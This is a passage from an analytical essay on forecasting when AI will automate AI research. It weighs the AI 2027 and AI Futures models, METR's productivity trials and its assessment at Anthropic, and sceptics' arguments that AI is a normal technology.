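The part of the model that did represent automated research implied, when titotal ran it backwards, that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI assistance over a similar period at only 3% to 30%. The model also applied this speed-up to the curve labelled "exponential", which therefore grew faster than exponentially.

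Lifland replied in the comments for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several mistakes, offered titotal a $500 reward and agreed to correct a graph that did not represent the model well. But he still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that forecasters should include important effects even without data to measure them. He thought the case for faster-than-exponential growth was strongest for very long tasks, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

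Lifland is right that leaving an effect out of a model amounts to assuming it is zero, which is also a guess. But titotal's main point still holds. The data were not enough to distinguish between the curves, so much of the result came from the forecasters' judgement about the shape. Such a model is useful for stating a judgement precisely and finding its consequences, but it isn't independent evidence that the judgement is correct.

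### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a replacement in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its three stages. The first forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The second forecasts when AI systems will match the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the forecasters call research taste. AI systems can then do all the research, and the third stage covers the period when they do it without people.

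Computing power for experiments now limits progress in every stage. Once AI systems write all the code, making them better coders helps less and less, because the code can't run until computers are free. Better taste still helps, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same computers. But with Lifland's central estimates, improvements in taste alone couldn't keep speeding up progress, because each doubling of the speed of research would take about 1.2 times as long as the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling had taken about 0.7 times as long as the last. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, though, and the doublings do get shorter in 38% of his simulations.

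His central date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The forecasters break down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from automated research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
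| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting an oversight. In the old model, doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, because β was set to zero in the equation for g, so improvements never got harder to find.

The forecasters said these changes to the model had moved their views more than new evidence had. This supports titotal's criticism, because it means the earlier date depended largely on how they had built the model. They also deserve credit for publishing the code, paying a critic and then moving the date by years.

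The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo found that replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one delayed his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. He also didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, and wondered whether it was one month or 100 years. Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's date. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

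In 2026 the group reduced its reliance on the time horizon by also extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On these estimates, the gain would rise from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up were only 1.2 times, reaching 20 would take 33 months. This method has a clearer endpoint, but the present speed-up is hard to measure. The forecasters also accounted for the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast acceleration after full automation less likely in their forecast.

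### What companies and researchers have measured

AI systems already do a large share of the work at some AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work led by Anthropic's Claude models, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

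These shares don't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI systems did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and the rest took as long as before, people would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. Companies may also give AI systems work that nobody would otherwise have done.

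Measures of activity tend to give larger gains than measures of results. Cunningham and colleagues collected several:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their productivity gain, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' own estimates in a METR survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
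| METR's experiment with experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI slowed them down |

The rows cover different groups and dates, so they aren't strictly comparable. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Naam's argument that METR's trend overstates progress in real research is another reason for caution. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores suggests a larger effect, but scores can also rise faster for other reasons, such as bigger training runs.

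Cunningham and colleagues, who include researchers at METR and several universities, tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They assumed that software efficiency and research input had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. For progress to keep up its pace without more staff or computers, AI systems that are 7 points better would have to triple research input, which is an increase of about 15% for each point.

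Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic offered when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

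The comparison is very rough, and other reasonable figures could reverse it. Estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. With tenfold growth and research input still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the fourfold gain came entirely with the last ten points, each of those points was worth about 14%, close to the original threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster, r may be lower than the calculation assumes.

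Feedback from automated research can change the trend even if it is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Suppose 1% faster growth in software efficiency adds enough AI research to raise growth by a further f%. That increase adds another f²%, and so on, so the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original gain. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is f = 1, where the sum no longer has a limit. The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff implies that f is about 0.56. If staff and computing power kept growing at their old rates, software progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times the pace those inputs would support alone. If the gain were twofold instead, f would be about 0.28 and the pace about 1.4 times as fast.

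Growth would later level off at a new steady rate, but while the pace was still rising, this would be hard to distinguish from the start of a runaway loop. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Effective compute combines computing power with software efficiency. If each had supplied half of the growth and computing power kept growing at its old pace, software progress would have to become five times as fast for the overall rate to triple. For the loop alone to cause that speedup, f would have to be 0.8.

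## Whether past forecasting errors carry over to automated research

People can accept that automated research would speed up AI progress and still expect it to arrive much later than forecasters predict. Simon and Minsky also had reasons for their dates, and the machines they predicted did not arrive by then. But recent AI forecasts support an equally simple argument that automated research will arrive earlier than predicted.

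### The sceptic's argument and its mirror

The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. Forecasts that a transformative technology would arrive soon were mostly too early.
2. The forecast that AI will soon automate AI research, and so speed up progress, is one of these.
3. The causes of the old errors are present here too.
4. Nothing we know about this case outweighs the record of the others.

Automated research will therefore probably come later than forecast.

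The opposite argument starts from recent forecasts that underestimated AI, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Another is a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Cotra was close on computer prices and company spending, but she assumed that software efficiency would grow by about 30% a year. Recent estimates are about 200% or more. Over six years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the faster one by about 730. If today's forecasters are making similar mistakes, automated research will probably come sooner than they expect.

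Both records can be accurate, because they mostly cover different people. The sceptic's examples come largely from enthusiasts, while the mirror argument relies on surveys and on panels of careful forecasters. If an enthusiast says 2028, a panel says 2050 and the event happens in 2036, the enthusiast was too early and the panel too late. Enthusiasts' forecasts have kept failing in recent years. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. So knowing only that a forecast is about AI doesn't tell us which way to correct it.

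The large collections of old forecasts also support only a weak version of the claim that such forecasts mostly predicted events too early. Many bold forecasts did not come true by their dates, but the events that did happen came before the forecast date about as often as after it.

It is also unclear whether the forecast of automated research resembles the forecasts that failed. It combines two claims. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they can do most AI research. This only requires measured trends to continue, and forecasts that relied on steady trends did comparatively well. The second is that progress will then speed up, and the old collections contain hardly any forecasts of that kind.

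### The case for AI as a normal technology

A sceptic who can explain why transformative technologies take so long doesn't need to count past failures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly adopt the products and adapt to them.

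The stages move at different speeds. A company can train a better language model in months, but a hospital can't reorganise itself around one that quickly, because mistakes are dangerous and the field is regulated. In fields like this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability. *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI will matter little.

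Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that evaluating a model "doesn't tell us if products are useful". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor reject support from readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their thesis is about how technologies spread, so one model's performance can't confirm or refute it, which makes the thesis hard to test in the short run.

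This is a strong argument about AI's effects on the economy, and the history of electric motors and of radiology software supports it. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company invents the method, builds the product and uses it. Its engineers can work with a new model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and they don't have to persuade an insurer first.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in another essay, *Could AI slow science?*, which describes a "production-progress paradox" in which scientists can publish more and more papers without science advancing any faster. AI companies could likewise write more code and run more experiments without getting better systems much sooner. This claim can already be partly checked, unlike the one about decades of adoption.

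### Forecasts that have come due

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

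METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against citing this as proof of an 18% gain, and METR calls the data unreliable.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has equal amounts of two kinds of work, and AI saves 10% of the time on one and 60% on the other. If she submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although AI saves her 35% across all her work. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The two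 trials are good evidence that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but the first tested tools that are now old, and the second doesn't establish how much newer ones help.

Surveys avoid this selection of tasks but rely on people's own estimates. In one survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. The respondents' figures imply that the gain from AI more than tripled in the first year, from 30% to 100%, but would grow by only half in the second, to 150%. The slower growth in the forecast might reflect the excessive caution described in the mirror argument, or the respondents might have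 remembered 2025 wrongly.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed set of forecasts, *AI 2027*. They later pointed out that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted.

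| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecasters got 65% by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the model behind it. The time horizon grew slightly faster than one prediction and only 0.66 times as fast as the other.

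The forecasters made their largest error in estimating how much AI was speeding up research. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial. By the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start of that year.

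An error of this size is modest by historical standards. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or roughly from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The forecasters moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. In August 2026, they estimated that actual progress was 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

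Forecasters also erred in both directions in a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI has reviewed. The survey was largely about tests related to AI research. Participants expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did.

Company executives' forecasts have been harder to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October he said that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. But according to Anthropic's later figures, AI wrote just over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. For his own company, then, the forecast was either a month late or at least eight months late,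 depending on what counts. For programmers in general he was far too early. In February 2026 METR cited a statistic that Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, though other companies' tools will have written some of the rest.

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, published that month, the company said that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The date was right if we accept OpenAI's definition and its judgement that the system met it. But like Ford's promise of a driverless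 car, this was a plan by the people who controlled the work. Success shows that OpenAI could estimate its own progress a year ahead. This is some evidence for its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, though that target is a much larger step.

In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI systems had clearly done two of the ten, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably done two more, a simple story game and mathematics good enough for a top journal. The blog's author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The count alone doesn't show this, because the probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by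 mid-August at a steady rate, and the actual number was between two and four.

### Which causes of error remain

Some causes of past forecasting errors apply largely unchanged to automated research. People still mistake test scores for useful work. AI was well ahead of the Planned Obsolescence forecasts in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. The author warns that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that METR's trend overstates what AI can do in real work.

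Forecasters can still overlook bottlenecks. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay contributed to the forecasts for the AI 2027 scenario, but in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) they expected everything to take much longer. One of their reasons was that an experiment can run for weeks or months before anyone learns what to try next. They also doubted that many AI companies would put most of their resources into AI for their own use. The AI 2027 forecasters later added the computing power for experiments to their model, which alone delayed their forecast date by about a year.

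Vague milestones are still a problem too. The AI Futures forecasters say a superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. No company is likely to make that choice in practice, so someone will have to guess which it would choose.

Even a numerical milestone can mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version would reasonably have assumed a lower figure.

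Slow adoption will still delay most effects on the wider economy. Inside an AI company, the corresponding obstacle is people's limited ability to supervise what the systems produce, rather than customers' reluctance. Merged code at Anthropic has risen eightfold. If each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, according to calculations by Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality matters most, since code that nobody has time to check properly might be worth much less.

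Forecasters' interests have changed as well. Cockcroft hoped that ZETA would work, but other physicists could measure its neutrons and did so within months. Now the companies that make forecasts also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data in 2026 and then removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the details outsiders have little to test a forecast against.

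A forecast can also fail because people act on it, as may have happened with the 1960 population formula. Schwarz and colleagues thought governments would probably intervene if AI took longer to develop than in the scenario, and that intervention might matter more than anything else. The AI Futures forecasters now give dates that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. This makes their forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow it down, but after any slowdown it would be hard to tell whether the forecasts had been right.

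Other lessons from the old cases apply only if progress continues at a constant rate. For example, a forecaster might think a milestone is three years away at the present pace when it is actually six.

| | Arrival if the distance is 3 years of progress | Arrival if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 3 years | 6 years |
| The pace doubles every year | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

At a constant pace, her mistake makes the forecast three years too early. If the pace doubles every year, the same mistake makes it only nine months too early. But if she expects the pace to double every year and it stays constant, she will forecast 1.6 years when the answer is 6. When progress speeds up, the forecast therefore depends less on judging the distance correctly and more on judging the acceleration correctly. The thirty-year delay in the chess forecast is little help in deciding how many years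 to add to a forecast of automated research.

Outdated facts, on the other hand, cause larger errors when progress speeds up. Someone who relies on a year-old picture of AI misses a year of progress, which amounts to two years of progress at the old pace if the pace has doubled. This error usually leads people to forecast developments too late, so it supports the mirror argument.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

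The sceptic also assumes that nothing about this case outweighs the record of earlier ones. The most direct test of that assumption is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

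This greatly surprised the AI Futures forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast, putting it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down.

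In their best argument, they extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up, and still get a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated also gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. If these estimates are right, a sceptic can't answer the argument by doubting that progress will keep accelerating. But the methods aren't independent, because they depend heavily on data from one company, and several rely on its staff's own ratings. METR called one set of those ratings, in which employees claimed to be about 12 times as productive, very weak evidence.

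METR's figure may also be too high. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase.

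The lower figure would remove most of the surprise. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast (1.4 to the power of 0.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A forecaster should also update less the more often METR would report a large speed-up when there wasn't one. Suppose she gives 80% probability to a model in which a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance, and 20% to a faster model in which it had a 50% chance. If METR's estimate is perfectly reliable, her confidence in the faster model should rise to about 76%. If METR would report such a figure 20% of the time even when the true speed-up was smaller, her confidence should rise only to about 39%. Readers can't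 work out this error rate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

Forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. During 2025 they mostly moved them later. Then, in the group that FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows, everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because new models had impressed him. In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed the dates and expressed more confidence in them. The METR report came out less than three months later. People whose dates move this much should probably give wider ranges.

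*Quickly, There's No Time*, a later post by thezvi, argues that "Past predictive failures are not what is important" and that we should look at what is coming. This is partly right, since a direct measurement of the pace of progress is better evidence than a comparison with fusion power. But past failures help us interpret the measurement, because they give us reason to ask whether faster improvement on well-defined tasks means faster improvement in research, and whether some other part of the work will hold it back. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

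### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The evidence so far is compatible with a modest speed-up or the start of a much larger one. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts with experience of AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely that computing power itself would grow much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training.

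Most of this gap seems to come from different views about what AI systems will be able to do. When METR told participants to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have changed few participants' views. Many expected AI to reach such scores by 2027 anyway, and one doubted that the test captured the novelty and planning that research needs. Both groups shared this long-standing worry about test scores.

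The experts and superforecasters disagreed more when asked to suppose that an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

The experts and superforecasters would still have disagreed about the effects of the acceleration even if it had happened. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they remained far apart. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided about whether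 it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such large changes. The superforecasters' position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

With so few participants, a median can depend on one or two people, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also chose experts who already forecast AI progress, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

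METR's later findings at Anthropic don't settle the question about acceleration either. Two years at twice the old pace amount to four years of progress, and the question requires six. The comparison is also inexact, because the pilot measured acceleration against 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period when AI was already improving faster than before.
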